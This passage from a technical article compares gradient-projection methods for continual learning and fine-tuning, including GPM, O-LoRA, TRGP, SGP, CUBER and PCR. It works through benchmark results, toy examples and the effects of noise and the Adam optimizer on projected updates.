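Wang and colleagues tested the effect by raising a from 10 to 50. On 25 tasks from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, forgetting (the average drop in accuracy since the network learned each task) rose from 6.05 to 11.57 points. Average accuracy peaked at 59.1% with a = 20 and fell to 57.14% at 50. On ten tasks from CIFAR-100, forgetting rose only from 1.6 to 2.98 points, and accuracy improved from 73.77% to 75.03% because loosening the protection helped new learning more than it harmed old knowledge.

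### How a layer runs out of free directions

Each protected direction removes one degree of freedom from every row of Δ. If each task protects another 100 independent directions in a layer with 1,000 input dimensions, 900 dimensions remain after the first task, 500 after the fifth and none after the tenth, so the layer's weights cannot change from the eleventh task on.

Learning becomes harder well before that point. If the rows of the candidate gradient pointed in random directions, projection would remove an average of 10% of the gradient's energy in the second task, 50% in the sixth and 90% in the tenth.

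Related tasks use up the space more slowly because they share directions. If half of each later task's 100 directions were already protected, the layer would have room for 19 tasks instead of ten. However, projection also removes more of the candidate gradient's energy when tasks overlap, because the gradient lies in the span of the new task's inputs and more of that span is protected. If a new task assigns different labels to the same images, the first layer's gradient lies entirely within the span of the old inputs, and exact projection deletes all of it. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* warns that these methods can break down when tasks have similar inputs, and some later variants relax the protection for closely related tasks.

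In Saha and colleagues' experiments on the scrambled digits, GPM protected 60 of the 100 input directions in one layer for the first task, then 22, 11, 4, 2 and 1 for the next five. That left no free directions in the layer for the last four of the ten tasks. The network could still learn those tasks because, by the end, GPM had protected only 543 of the 784 directions in the first layer, which held 87% of the weights.

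Dissimilar tasks use up a network's available space faster. Five different image datasets took up 78% of the space in one type of network, while 20 tasks drawn from a single dataset took up 76%. Average accuracy on the five datasets was 91.22%, close to the 91.54% from joint training, so accuracy did not reflect how little space was left.

A method can also score well on forgetting while learning tasks less well. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, GPM's forgetting rounded to zero, but its average accuracy was 72.48%, compared with 79.58% for joint training. Since GPM forgot almost nothing, nearly all of the gap must come from tasks it learned less well to begin with. GPM was still more accurate than A-GEM (63.98%) and slightly more accurate than replay (71.73%).

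### Orthogonal adapters for language models

Low-rank adapters suggest a cheaper way to describe what an old task used. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, proposed O-LoRA, which trains a new adapter for each task and freezes the earlier ones. An adapter adds a product AB to a weight matrix, where A has only a few columns. O-LoRA assumes that the columns of an old adapter's A approximate the span of the old task's gradients. It adds a penalty to the new task's loss, proportional to

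Σᵢ ‖AᵢᵀAₜ‖²

where Aₜ belongs to the new task and the sum runs over all earlier tasks. The penalty is zero when the new columns are perpendicular to all the old ones.

This protection is weaker than the null-space condition. The penalty discourages overlap but does not rule it out. Also, the columns of A in the paper's formula are directions in the layer's output, not its input. Even when the penalty reaches zero, the new adapter can still change the output for an old input x by adding a nonzero AₜBₜx that is perpendicular to what the old adapters contribute.

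The penalty still helped considerably. With T5-Large, a language model with 770 million weights, average accuracy after four text-classification tasks was 75.8% with the penalty, 66.4% for separate adapters without it, and 80.0% for joint training. After 15 tasks, the figures were 69.6%, 61.2% and 76.5%. The paper doesn't test sequences of hundreds of tasks, and perfectly perpendicular adapters with eight columns each would fill a 1,000-dimensional layer after 125 tasks.

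GORP, introduced in *Continual Gradient Low-Rank Projection Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), projects the gradients themselves. It builds its protected subspace from Adam's first moment, a running average of recent gradients, because a small sample of inputs may represent a language model's training data poorly. After each task, GORP applies an SVD to this average and adds the main directions to the subspace. It keeps the subspace at a fixed size by dropping the directions with the smallest singular values. The subspace therefore never fills the layer, but the dropped directions are no longer protected. The average also mostly reflects the latest gradients, with about 90% of its weight on the last 22 steps at Adam's usual setting.

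On the same T5-Large benchmarks, GORP reached 79.8% after four tasks and 76.0% after 15, almost matching joint training. Forgetting was 0.8 and 4.3 points, compared with 7.8 and 16.4 for O-LoRA. Projection explains only part of the improvement over O-LoRA, because GORP also trains full weight matrices alongside the adapters. In the four-task ablation, projecting the adapters' gradients without training the full matrices raised accuracy by 0.7 points over O-LoRA. Training the full matrices without that projection raised it by 2.0 points, and the complete method raised it by 3.9.

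Another design needs no record of earlier tasks. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies an SVD to the model's current weights and confines each new adapter to directions with small singular values. It then merges the adapter into the weights before the next task. However, old inputs may still vary along those low-singular-value directions, so this rule does not ensure that ΔK = 0.

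### Estimating gradients from pre-training

All of these methods can record a task's directions when the task ends, but people who fine-tune a published language model usually have no access to its pre-training data, so they cannot compute the gradients needed to protect its general knowledge. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* with EOUPCT, which uses the original model to generate substitute data.

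The method puts a soft prompt, a short series of trainable vectors, in front of the original model's input. The model then generates a sequence of blended word vectors instead of definite words, so that gradients can flow back to the prompt. The estimated pre-training loss is the mean squared difference between the original and fine-tuned models' internal representations of this sequence. The gradient of this loss is the protected gradient.

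EOUPCT trains the prompt to expose the knowledge that the new task threatens most. It takes a trial step along the new task's gradient and adjusts the prompt to make the estimated loss after that step as large as possible. A further penalty discourages estimates that resemble those from earlier tasks. The update then combines both kinds of projection:

1. Always-on projection removes from the new task's gradient and from the estimated gradient everything in the span of the stored gradients of earlier fine-tuning tasks.
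2. If the two remaining gradients conflict, conflict-only projection removes the opposing part of the new task's gradient.
3. The model takes a step along the sum of the two.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned six models on 15 language tasks in three orders. The table shows results for Gemma2-9B. The task score is ROUGE, which measures overlap with reference answers, averaged over the three orders. The other columns show the points lost on three groups of MMLU subjects.

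| Method | Task score | Loss, science and mathematics | Loss, humanities | Loss, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 40.8 | 11.5 | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| O-LoRA | 45.2 | 10.3 | 12.8 | 9.5 |
| EOUPCT | 53.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 5.4 |

O-LoRA protected general knowledge only slightly better than an ordinary adapter, which is unsurprising because its penalty covers only earlier fine-tuning tasks. The differences were smaller on Qwen3-8B, where science and mathematics scores fell by 2.9 points with O-LoRA and 1.4 with EOUPCT.

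It is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from projection, because EOUPCT's final step also includes the estimated gradient itself. Adding this gradient trains the model to stay close to the original model on the generated data, much as replay would. In an ablation on Qwen3-4B, removing the projection against the estimated gradient lowered the task score from 50.7 to 47.4 and the MMLU score from 60.2 to 57.9. However, none of the four ablations removes the added gradient while keeping the projection.

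The estimate is also uninformative at the start of fine-tuning, when the two models are identical. The estimated loss and its gradient are then zero, whatever the prompt generates, so EOUPCT has no gradient to project against until the model has begun to drift.

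## What the removed component contributes to learning

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, which it multiplies by an input of 1. The correct output is 1.0 for both an old task and a new one, but training on the old task stopped early and left w at 0.8, so the error on each task is 0.2. GPM has stored the old input direction, which is the only direction in this model, so it removes the whole gradient of the new task's loss and both errors stay at 0.2. With the loss ½(w − 1)² and a learning rate of 0.5, a plain gradient step on the new data would move w to 0.9 and halve both errors.

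The first-order formula gives the general rule. Write a for the gradient of the old loss, b for the candidate gradient and r for the removed component. Keeping r in the update would have two effects:

change in new loss ≈ −η⟨b, r⟩ = −η‖r‖²

change in old loss ≈ −η⟨a, r⟩

To first order, deleting a nonzero r always makes the new task's loss fall more slowly, but it can help or hurt the old task. In the example, a, b and r all equal −0.2, so keeping r would lower both losses at a rate of 0.04. If the new data required 0.6 instead, r would be +0.2, and keeping it would raise the old loss at the same rate. GPM stores old inputs but no old answers, so it cannot distinguish these cases and deletes r in both. Conflict-only projection can distinguish them, but it needs a gradient for the old task.

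Removing a gradient component can therefore reduce two kinds of transfer. Forward transfer is the effect of earlier training on how well a network learns a new task. Backward transfer is the effect of later training on accuracy on old tasks, and it is called forgetting when it is negative.

*Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports accuracy on each new task immediately after training on it. GPM averaged 71.53% across ten CIFAR-100 tasks, about 6 points below replay (77.13%) and A-GEM (77.48%). Its final accuracy was still higher than theirs, but only because they forgot more.

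### Reusing old weights for related tasks

Several repairs for GPM are meant to recover this lost learning. In *TRGP*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2022) conjectured that projection does the most harm when a new task is strongly correlated with an old one, and gave two toy examples. In the first, the new task has the same labels as the old task, but every input has its sign flipped. The inputs of both tasks span the same subspace, so projection removes the whole gradient and the layer keeps its old weights W, although the new task requires −W. In the second, the inputs of the two tasks are perpendicular, so projection removes nothing and the weights can move in the new task's steepest descent direction.

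The sign-flip example shows a real loss for the new task, but the deletion is also necessary. A linear layer cannot give the same nonzero output for x and −x, so restoring the deleted component would ruin the old task. TRGP avoids this problem by leaving the shared weights protected and giving the new task a modified version of them:

W′ = W − WBBᵀ + WBQBᵀ

The columns of B are the old task's protected directions, and Q is a small square matrix that the network learns for the new task. If Q is the identity matrix, W′ equals W. If Q is minus the identity and the rows of W lie within the old directions, W′ equals −W, which solves the sign-flip example. The network applies Q only for the new task, so using it requires knowing which task each input belongs to.

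For each layer, TRGP chooses which old tasks' weights to reuse. Before training, it computes the new task's gradient on one batch and measures how much of the gradient's length lies in each old task's subspace. An old task qualifies if that share is at least one half, which means that projecting out its subspace would remove at least 25% of the gradient's energy. TRGP reuses weights from at most two qualifying tasks, choosing those with the largest shares.

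On the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, TRGP raised average accuracy to 74.46%, about 2 points above GPM, with the same 0.9 points of forgetting. On the five image datasets, it reached 93.56%, about 2 points above both GPM and joint training. TRGP can beat joint training here because it gives each task its own version of the weights.

Those versions take up a lot of memory. Yang and colleagues found that after 20 tasks on miniImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, TRGP had added about 50 times as many parameters as the original network had. They also tested a version that kept the network's size fixed and penalized changes to the old weights. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was between 71.96% and 72.49%, no better than GPM's. On scrambled digits it reached at most 76.57%, compared with GPM's 93.91%. Much of TRGP's advantage therefore seems to depend on the extra parameters.

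### Reopening part of the protected subspace

Yang and colleagues' restricted orthogonal gradient projection (ROGO) keeps the network at a fixed size and allows updates along some of the protected directions. It finds the main directions of the new task's gradients, then searches the protected subspace for directions at a small angle to these and reopens them to updates. A penalty limits how far the weights can move along the reopened directions. ROGO repeats the search after a few passes through the data because the gradients change during training.

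ROGO reached 74.04% on CIFAR-100, 1.56 points above GPM, and its accuracy on new tasks immediately after training was 3.69 points higher. On 20 miniImageNet tasks, final accuracy was 63.66%, compared with 60.41% for GPM. The gains were much smaller where GPM already learned new tasks well. On scrambled digits, for example, final accuracy was only 0.29 points higher and accuracy on new tasks was slightly lower.

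The gain depends on reopening only a small part of the subspace. In the best CIFAR-100 setting, ROGO reopened between 10% and 26% of the protected directions in the convolutional layers and less than 1% in the fully connected layers. When a much looser rule reopened between 35% and 81% of each layer's protected directions, forgetting rose from 1.43 to 2.97 points and accuracy fell to 71.97%, below GPM's. Removing the penalty on movement also eliminated the gain.

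Scaled gradient projection (SGP) reopens directions by degrees. Saha and Roy (2023), in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, noted that GPM blocks every stored direction completely, even though the old inputs vary much more along some of these directions than along others. SGP gives each direction an importance based on its singular value σᵢ:

λᵢ = (α + 1)σᵢ / (ασᵢ + σₘₐₓ)

SGP multiplies the candidate's component along each direction by 1 − λᵢ, where λᵢ is the direction's importance. With singular values of 10, 5 and 1 and α = 1, the importances are 1, 0.67 and 0.18. SGP therefore removes the component along the first direction, keeps a third of the second and keeps 82% of the third. A larger α brings the method closer to GPM. Importances add up across tasks until they reach 1, so SGP eventually removes the whole component along a direction that several tasks use.

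SGP reached 76.05% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 62.83% on miniImageNet, 3.57 and 2.42 points above GPM. Its accuracy on new tasks immediately after training was about 5 and 4 points higher, but it also forgot slightly more. Saha and Roy also trained an agent on six Atari games in sequence, where SGP accumulated 12% more normalized reward than GPM. The method needs no old data and took at most 17% more training time.

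SGP does not test whether a component helps or harms the old tasks. It keeps more of the candidate in directions where the old inputs vary little, on the assumption that mistakes there do less damage. Its gains therefore suggest that GPM protects many directions more strictly than the old tasks require, but they are not evidence of backward transfer. Noise-aware soft projection also removes only part of a component, but it accounts for gradient noise.

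### When new training improves old tasks

CUBER, which Lin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Not-Forgetting*, introduced, looks for components that help both tasks. It stores one loss gradient for each old task as well as the task's protected directions. Before training on a new task, it sorts the old tasks for each layer:

- If little of the new gradient lies in an old task's subspace, CUBER projects as GPM does.
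- If much of the gradient lies there but conflicts with the stored gradient, CUBER still projects, and reuses the old weights through a TRGP matrix.
- If much of the gradient lies there and agrees with the stored gradient, CUBER keeps the component. It also uses a TRGP matrix and penalizes large changes within the old subspace.

Lin and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an unprojected step lowers the combined loss at least as much as a projected one. For very small steps, one condition is that at least 71% of the new gradient's length lies in the old subspace, so projection would remove at least half of its squared length. Another is that the old and new gradients agree strongly enough. The experiments used looser thresholds, requiring only half of the length and an inner product that was not negative.

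An update can help an old task at first and harm it later, so CUBER repeats the comparison during training and resumes projection when the gradients no longer agree. But the stored gradient comes from the end of the old task and does not change as the weights move. In the one-weight example, suppose w = 1.3 fits the new data best. The new gradient keeps the same sign as w passes 1.0, so the gradients still appear to agree even though the old error has started to rise. At 1.3 the old error would be 0.3, larger than at the start. The penalty on movement reduces this risk but does not remove it.

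The table compares the four repairs with GPM. The figures are average percentage accuracy after the last task, with the gain over GPM in brackets.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | miniImageNet, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPM | 72.48 | 60.41 |
| TRGP | 74.46 (+1.98) | 61.78 (+1.37) |
| ROGO | 74.04 (+1.56) | 63.66 (+3.25) |
| SGP | 76.05 (+3.57) | 62.83 (+2.42) |
| CUBER | 75.54 (+3.06) | 62.67 (+2.26) |

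The miniImageNet figures are harder to compare because training lengths differed. SGP followed GPM's schedule of 10 passes through each task's data, while CUBER allowed up to 100. When Saha and Roy ran TRGP themselves, it reached only 60.93%, about half a point above GPM.

CUBER improved performance on old tasks only slightly, with average backward transfer of +0.13 points on CIFAR-100 and +0.23 on miniImageNet, compared with −0.9 and −0.7 for GPM. Most of CUBER's advantage came from learning new tasks better. TRGP is a better baseline than GPM for judging the restored component, since CUBER includes TRGP's matrices. The difference in final accuracy between CUBER and TRGP was about 1 point on CIFAR-100, miniImageNet and scrambled digits, and close to zero on the five unrelated datasets.

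Lin and colleagues also built a sequence of seven CIFAR-100 tasks, some of which shared classes. The overlap should favour backward transfer, but their method averaged only +0.28 points, compared with −0.18 for TRGP.

### Why much of the removed component is harmful

Backward transfer may be small because a well-trained old task has little left to gain. The first-order formula leaves out curvature, which the next term in the approximation includes:

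L(θ − ηd) − L(θ) ≈ −η⟨g, d⟩ + ½η²dᵀHd

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. At the end of training on an old task, g is close to zero, so the first term almost vanishes. The second term is positive wherever the loss curves upwards, whether the step goes along d or −d. In the one-weight example, if training on the old task had left w at 1.0, any movement would have increased that task's error.

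*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) argues that gradient projection works mainly through this second term, by steering new updates away from the directions in which the old losses curve most sharply. It reports that conflict with the old tasks' gradients causes negligible forgetting. If so, much of the removed component would have caused forgetting even without first-order conflict. This fits the ROGO ablation, in which reopening too many directions increased forgetting and lowered accuracy below GPM's.

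The component that projection removes can help the new task even though it harms the old one. A repair to projection is therefore better judged by how much new learning it recovers for each point of forgetting it adds. The hardest case is strongly related objectives, such as safety and general ability when the two are entangled in a language model.

### Accepting, projecting or discarding each update

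The repairs above mainly select which directions to reopen. Selective Forgetting-Aware Optimization (SFAO), from *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, instead chooses at every step whether to accept, project or discard the candidate update. For each layer, it compares the candidate with a random sample of stored gradients and takes the largest cosine. If that cosine is above an upper threshold, SFAO accepts the candidate unchanged. If it is at or below a lower threshold, SFAO discards the candidate. Between the two, it projects the candidate away from all stored gradients, as OGD does.

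Using the largest cosine weakens the protection, because agreement with one stored gradient can hide a conflict with another, much as A-GEM's averaging can. In the A-GEM example, the candidate (1, −0.5) has cosines of 0.89 and −0.45 with the two old gradients. With an upper threshold of 0.85, SFAO accepts it unchanged and the second old loss rises. The paper argues that acceptance is safe because even the smallest sampled cosine is nonnegative, but the rule checks only the largest.

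The discard rule can also waste useful signal. The experiments use a lower threshold of −0.0001, so SFAO drops an update that conflicts even very slightly with every sampled gradient. Ordinary projection would keep nearly all of that update if the stored gradients covered few directions.

On five tasks of two digits each, OGD showed a severe loss of plasticity. The table gives percentage accuracy after the whole sequence.

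| Method | First task | Last task | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 67.4 | 91.0 | 75.7 |
| OGD | 99.9 | 42.7 | 68.0 |
| SFAO | 93.6 | 86.8 | 80.5 |

OGD protected the first task almost perfectly but learned so little of the last task that its average fell below that of unprotected training. SFAO avoided most of this loss and stored 154 megabytes of gradients, compared with 1,442 for OGD.

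The advantage did not extend to most other benchmarks. OGD had the higher average accuracy on scrambled digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at every SFAO threshold in the paper's comparison. The pattern reversed on CIFAR-100 with a small network, where OGD reached 66.0% on the last task and SFAO only 23.6%. OGD's store of gradients had a size limit in that experiment, which may have left OGD more room to learn.

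### When the aligned component matters

The CORD experiments directly compare conflict-only and always-on projection in a language model. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion weights, on a reward objective using GRPO and a distillation objective. In distillation, the teacher is a copy of the model with written advice added to its prompt, and it scores the actions that the model chose without the advice. The main comparison uses WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent must find and buy a product that meets every requirement in an instruction.

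The table shows the percentage of successful purchases after 150 training iterations at two distillation weights, λ.

| Protected objective | Projection | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 55.75 | 56.75 |
| Reward | Conflict-only | 59.35 | 61.85 |
| Reward | Always-on | 62.65 | 61.25 |
| Distillation | Conflict-only | 58.35 | 61.90 |
| Distillation | Always-on | 38.90 | 62.10 |
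| Neither (PCGrad) | Conflict-only | 63.10 | 58.85 |

The 38.90% result shows how much deleting an aligned component may harm learning. When λ is small, the reward gradient makes up most of the update, and it also lowers the distillation loss whenever the two gradients agree. Always-on protection of distillation removes that shared component from the reward gradient and leaves only the tiny distillation gradient in its place.

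Suppose the reward gradient is (0.6, 0.8), the distillation gradient before weighting is (1, 0), and λ is 0.001. Their weighted sum is (0.601, 0.8), which lowers the unweighted distillation loss at a rate of 0.601. Always-on protection of distillation changes the update to (0.001, 0.8). Progress on the reward objective falls by about 36%, and progress on distillation falls by more than 99%, to 0.001. The guarantee still holds, because it covers only the progress that the weighted distillation gradient would have made alone. Protecting the reward gradient instead changes the weighted sum by less than 0.1% of its length.

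An aligned component therefore matters most when it belongs to the gradient that drives most of the learning and the protected gradient is too small to replace that component.

This explanation does not account for the results at the larger weight, where all four single-protection settings scored between 61.25% and 62.10%. In the toy example, raising λ to 0.005 gives an update of (0.005, 0.8), which is almost as damaging. The real gradients may have developed differently during the two runs, or the 38.90% run may have been unusually poor. Each setting had one training seed, which is too few to tell these possibilities apart.

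The four evaluations of each trained model varied by only about 1 point, but that reflects randomness in the model's answers, not in its training. A model from a second set, with the same nominal settings as the one that scored 61.85%, scored 55.55%. This 6.3-point difference is larger than the difference between conflict-only and always-on protection of the reward gradient at either weight. Only the drop to 38.90% clearly exceeds it.

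Conflict-only projection can also reduce performance. Yu and colleagues continued training one model for five rounds on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. With a batch size of 128, the model succeeded on 55.86% of tasks when projection protected distillation, compared with 61.81% without projection. The 95% interval for this drop was about 1 to 11 points, but it reflects variation between test tasks, not between training runs. With a batch size of 64, projection that protected distillation scored about 2 points higher than no projection.

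The main experiments protected the reward gradient and projected the distillation gradient only when the two conflicted. Across three versions of the distillation loss, success on ALFWorld rose by 1.5, 3.9 and 15.9 points. On WebShop, two versions improved by 3.6 and 3.9 points and the third lost 0.3. With a 7-billion-parameter model, both versions tested improved on ALFWorld, but on WebShop one gained 2.9 points and the other lost 1.8. Computing separate gradients made the weight-update stage take 1.78 times as long, which Yu and colleagues estimate would lengthen a full training iteration by about 20%.

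The gain of 15.9 points came from a recipe in which the distillation gradient did not depend on the teacher's scores. The gradient raised the probability of the words the model had just produced, whether or not they led to success, so the component that projection removed contained no guidance from the teacher. On ALFWorld, reward training alone gave 71.3% success. Adding the distillation gradient lowered this to 65.0% without projection and raised it to 80.9% with projection.

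## Noise, step size and the Adam optimizer

The guarantee behind gradient projection holds for a very small step along exactly known gradients. Real training takes steps of finite length, estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, and usually passes the projected gradient to the Adam optimizer, which rescales it. Each of these differences can move the weights in a direction that the projection was meant to rule out.

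### What remains after a finite step

Projection sets the first-order term of the protected loss to zero. By the second-order formula from the previous section, a step along the projected candidate b̃ still changes that loss by about

½η²b̃ᵀHb̃

where H now describes the curvature of the protected loss. The change is an increase wherever that loss curves upwards along b̃. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, derive the same remainder for the loss on a retain set.

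In the worked example for A-GEM, the protected gradient is a = (3, 4), the candidate is b = (1, −2) and the projected gradient is b̃ = (1.6, −1.2), which has a squared length of 4. Suppose the protected loss has a curvature of 10 in every direction and the learning rate is 0.1. After projection, the loss still rises by the remainder, ½ × 0.01 × 10 × 4 = 0.2. Without projection, it would rise by 0.75, of which 0.5 comes from the conflict and 0.25 from curvature. At a learning rate of 0.25, the remainder grows to 1.25, which equals the first-order increase that projection prevents.

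Halving the learning rate quarters the remainder per step and halves it over the same distance. Adding the protected gradient to the update also helps. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step along a + b̃ lowers the protected loss by 1.05, even with the effect of curvature included. When the conflict is weak, however, curvature may do more harm than the conflict, because the first-order damage shrinks with the cosine but the remainder does not.

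The protected gradient also changes as the weights move. After one step in the example, it is (1.4, 5.2) and its inner product with b̃ is −4, so b̃, which was perpendicular to the original gradient, conflicts with the new one. Ten steps along the original b̃ would raise the protected loss by 20, compared with only 2 if each step used a new projection of the same length. Methods that store their directions once, such as OGD, can make this error. Sun and colleagues refresh their reference gradients only periodically in safety training, and they qualify their guarantee for this reason.

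Curvature in the candidate's own loss can also move training towards protected directions. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why harmless fine-tuning erodes safety even when its first gradient is perpendicular to the safety-relevant directions. In a toy example, the fine-tuning loss is −x − γxy and only y affects safety. At the starting point (0, 0), the gradient is (−1, 0), so training moves only x. As x grows, the gradient gains a component of −γx along y, so training starts to move y too. After a training time t, x is about t and y is about ½γt². If the safety loss is proportional to y², it grows as t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

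Springer and colleagues prove this fourth-power growth for early training, assuming the original model is already optimal for safety. They conclude that null-space projection and other first-order defences address only the start of the process. However, their theorem describes training without projection. In the toy example, deleting the y component at every step would keep y at zero. The criticism is stronger for methods that rely on gradients being perpendicular at the start, and for cases where the sensitive directions change during training.

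### Conflicts that arise by chance

A gradient computed on a small batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient on all the data. Suppose the true protected gradient is (1, 0) and the true candidate gradient is (0.2, 1), so the two objectives agree slightly. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 affects the candidate's first entry, that entry is negative in about 34% of batches. In those batches, conflict-only projection corrects a conflict that the true gradients do not have. A batch 16 times as large reduces the share to about 5%.

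In ordinary training, positive and negative errors cancel over many batches. Conflict-only projection sets negative first entries to zero and keeps positive ones, which raises the average first entry in this example from 0.2 to about 0.32. The average update therefore favours the protected objective more than the true candidate does.

Noise in the protected gradient weakens the protection, because projection then removes the wrong direction from the update. In high dimensions, random noise is nearly perpendicular to both true gradients, so the fraction of first-order harm that projection prevents is about the same as the fraction of the measured protected gradient's squared length that is signal. If noise makes up 90% of the squared length, projection prevents only about 10% of the harm. A larger reference batch may therefore improve protection more than a more elaborate projection rule.

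Opposing gradients are common even within a single objective. *GUPO* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients that different questions produced in the same mini-batches of GRPO training, and 262 of 563 pairs (46.5%) conflicted. All of these gradients came from the same reward objective, so a negative inner product between two small samples is poor evidence that two objectives oppose each other. Still, mini-batches with many conflicts tended to produce smaller improvements on validation data.

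### Keeping part of the removed component

Probabilistic Conflict Resolution (PCR), which Qiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *On the Plasticity and Stability for Post-Training Large Language Models*, takes noise into account when it projects. It splits the GRPO objective in two. The reward provides the candidate gradient, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference model provides the protected gradient. When the two conflict, PCR keeps a fraction k of the removed component r:

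update = b̃ + kr, with k = s²ₐ / (s²ₐ + s²_b)

Here s²ₐ and s²_b are the variances of the protected and candidate gradients, each summarized by a single number. When the protected gradient is far more precise than the candidate, k is close to 0 and the rule becomes ordinary projection, while in the opposite case k is close to 1 and PCR keeps nearly the whole component. In the worked example, variances of 1 for the protected gradient and 3 for the candidate give k = 0.25 and an update of (1.45, −1.4). The protected loss then rises at a rate of 1.25, compared with 5 for the original candidate.

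The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. PCR treats the measured conflict as a noisy observation of the ideal movement along the protected gradient, and assumes beforehand that this movement is probably close to zero. Qiang and colleagues prove that their k then minimizes the expected squared error. The proof uses s²ₐ as the variance of the ideal movement, which is questionable because the noise in an estimate of the protected gradient does not determine how much damage to the protected objective is acceptable. A larger reference batch would lower s²ₐ and make the projection stricter, even though neither objective had changed.

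PCR applies the rule only to the feed-forward layers, which Qiang and colleagues regard as the main store of factual knowledge. It uses the ordinary weighted sum for the attention layers. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the cosines between the objectives' gradients were negative throughout training in the middle and deep feed-forward layers. Conflict that persistent is unlikely to be accidental, so PCR may also keep some of the harmful component there.

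The table gives average percentage accuracy on five mathematics tests that the PCR and GUPO papers share. GUPO estimates how much each question's gradient varies under small changes to the model's last trainable layer and gives the steadier gradients more weight, without using projection.

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | PCR | GUPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 54.5 | 55.0 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
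| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9 | 46.0 | 48.5 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.1 | 65.1 | 67.6 | 67.0 |

PCR improved on GRPO by about 2.5 points on all three models, but GUPO gained about as much without projection. GUPO worked best at a mild setting, with 90% of the total weight still divided equally between questions. These results suggest that accounting for noise helps, but they do not show that projection is the best way to do it. In an ablation, setting PCR's strength automatically worked better than removing a fixed 20%, 50% or 80% of the conflict. Neither that test nor the main comparison included full projection, the method PCR is supposed to improve on.

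Qiang and colleagues also measured language quality by perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. With standard GRPO, slightly weakening the drift penalty sharply increased perplexity, and slightly strengthening it suppressed the gains in reasoning. PCR improved accuracy on competition mathematics while perplexity held steady. That is encouraging, but perplexity on encyclopedia text can fail to reflect losses in other abilities, such as following instructions.

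### How Adam changes a projected update

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight. The first, m, averages recent gradients, and the second, v, averages their squares. With the usual settings, and leaving out a correction for the first few steps, each update is

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

θ ← θ − ηm / (√v + ε)

The denominator √v is a running root-mean-square of each weight's past gradients, so weights take steps of similar size whether their gradients are large or small. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.

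This rescaling can cancel a partial projection. If a weight has a steady gradient of 0.2, then m and √v are both 0.2, and the weight moves by η at each step. If a projection method halves the gradient to 0.1, the weight moves less at first, because m adjusts within tens of steps while v takes thousands. Eventually both m and √v fall to 0.1, and the weight moves by η at each step again. A projection that removes the weight's whole gradient avoids this problem, because m falls to zero.

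Complete deletion also fails when the protected direction involves several weights, because Adam rescales each weight's entry separately. For example, the projected gradient (1, −1) is perpendicular to the protected gradient (1, 1). If Adam divides the two entries by 1 and 10, the update becomes (1, −0.1), whose inner product with (1, 1) is 0.9. In this case the error lowers the protected loss. But if the projected gradient is (−1, 1), the same division gives (−1, 0.1), and the protected loss rises at a rate of 0.9 per unit of step size.

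The running average m can also carry components of old gradients into the current step. If the protected subspace stays fixed and the method projects every gradient, m stays within the permitted directions. *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) relies on this property but notes that finite steps and Adam's scaling of individual weights leave some error. A-GEM's protected gradient changes at every step, so m can contain components that did not conflict with earlier protected gradients but conflict with the current one. AdamW also shrinks all weights slightly at each step, and projecting the gradient does not affect that shrinkage.

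### Projecting after the rescaling

Adam-NSCL, the null-space method described earlier, projects Adam's finished update instead of the raw gradient. This keeps the update within the permitted directions, but the update may no longer lower the candidate's loss. Suppose the protected gradient is (1, 1), the candidate is (−1, −2), and Adam again divides by 1 and 10. The rescaled candidate is (−1, −0.2), and projecting it gives (−0.4, 0.4). A step along this update doesn't change the protected loss to first order, but it raises the candidate's loss at a rate of 0.4. Projecting the raw candidate would give (0.5, −0.5), which points the opposite way and lowers the candidate's loss.

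A correction that accounts for the rescaling avoids both errors. It subtracts a multiple of the rescaled protected gradient, (1, 0.1), instead of the original protected gradient, (1, 1). The result is about (0.09, −0.09), which is perpendicular to (1, 1) and still lowers the candidate's loss.

Combining the two operations carelessly can greatly increase forgetting. *ONG* (Yadav, Mendoza and Korrapati, 2025) added projection to natural gradient descent, which rescales gradients by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how strongly each weight direction affects the model's output probabilities. It rescaled both the new gradients and the stored OGD gradients, then projected as usual. On 15 tasks of scrambled digits, forgetting rose from 4.2 points with OGD to 58.7, and average accuracy fell from 82.7% to 32.5%. Accuracy on the last task was slightly higher than with OGD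 (96.4% compared with 93.4%), so the network still learned new tasks well but forgot the old ones.

This probably happens because an update perpendicular to a rescaled gradient is generally not perpendicular to the original gradient, which determines how the old outputs change. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Garg, Kolhe and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the Fisher matrix to define which directions count as perpendicular. Its method, FOPNG, approximates the matrix with one number per weight to keep the computation practical.

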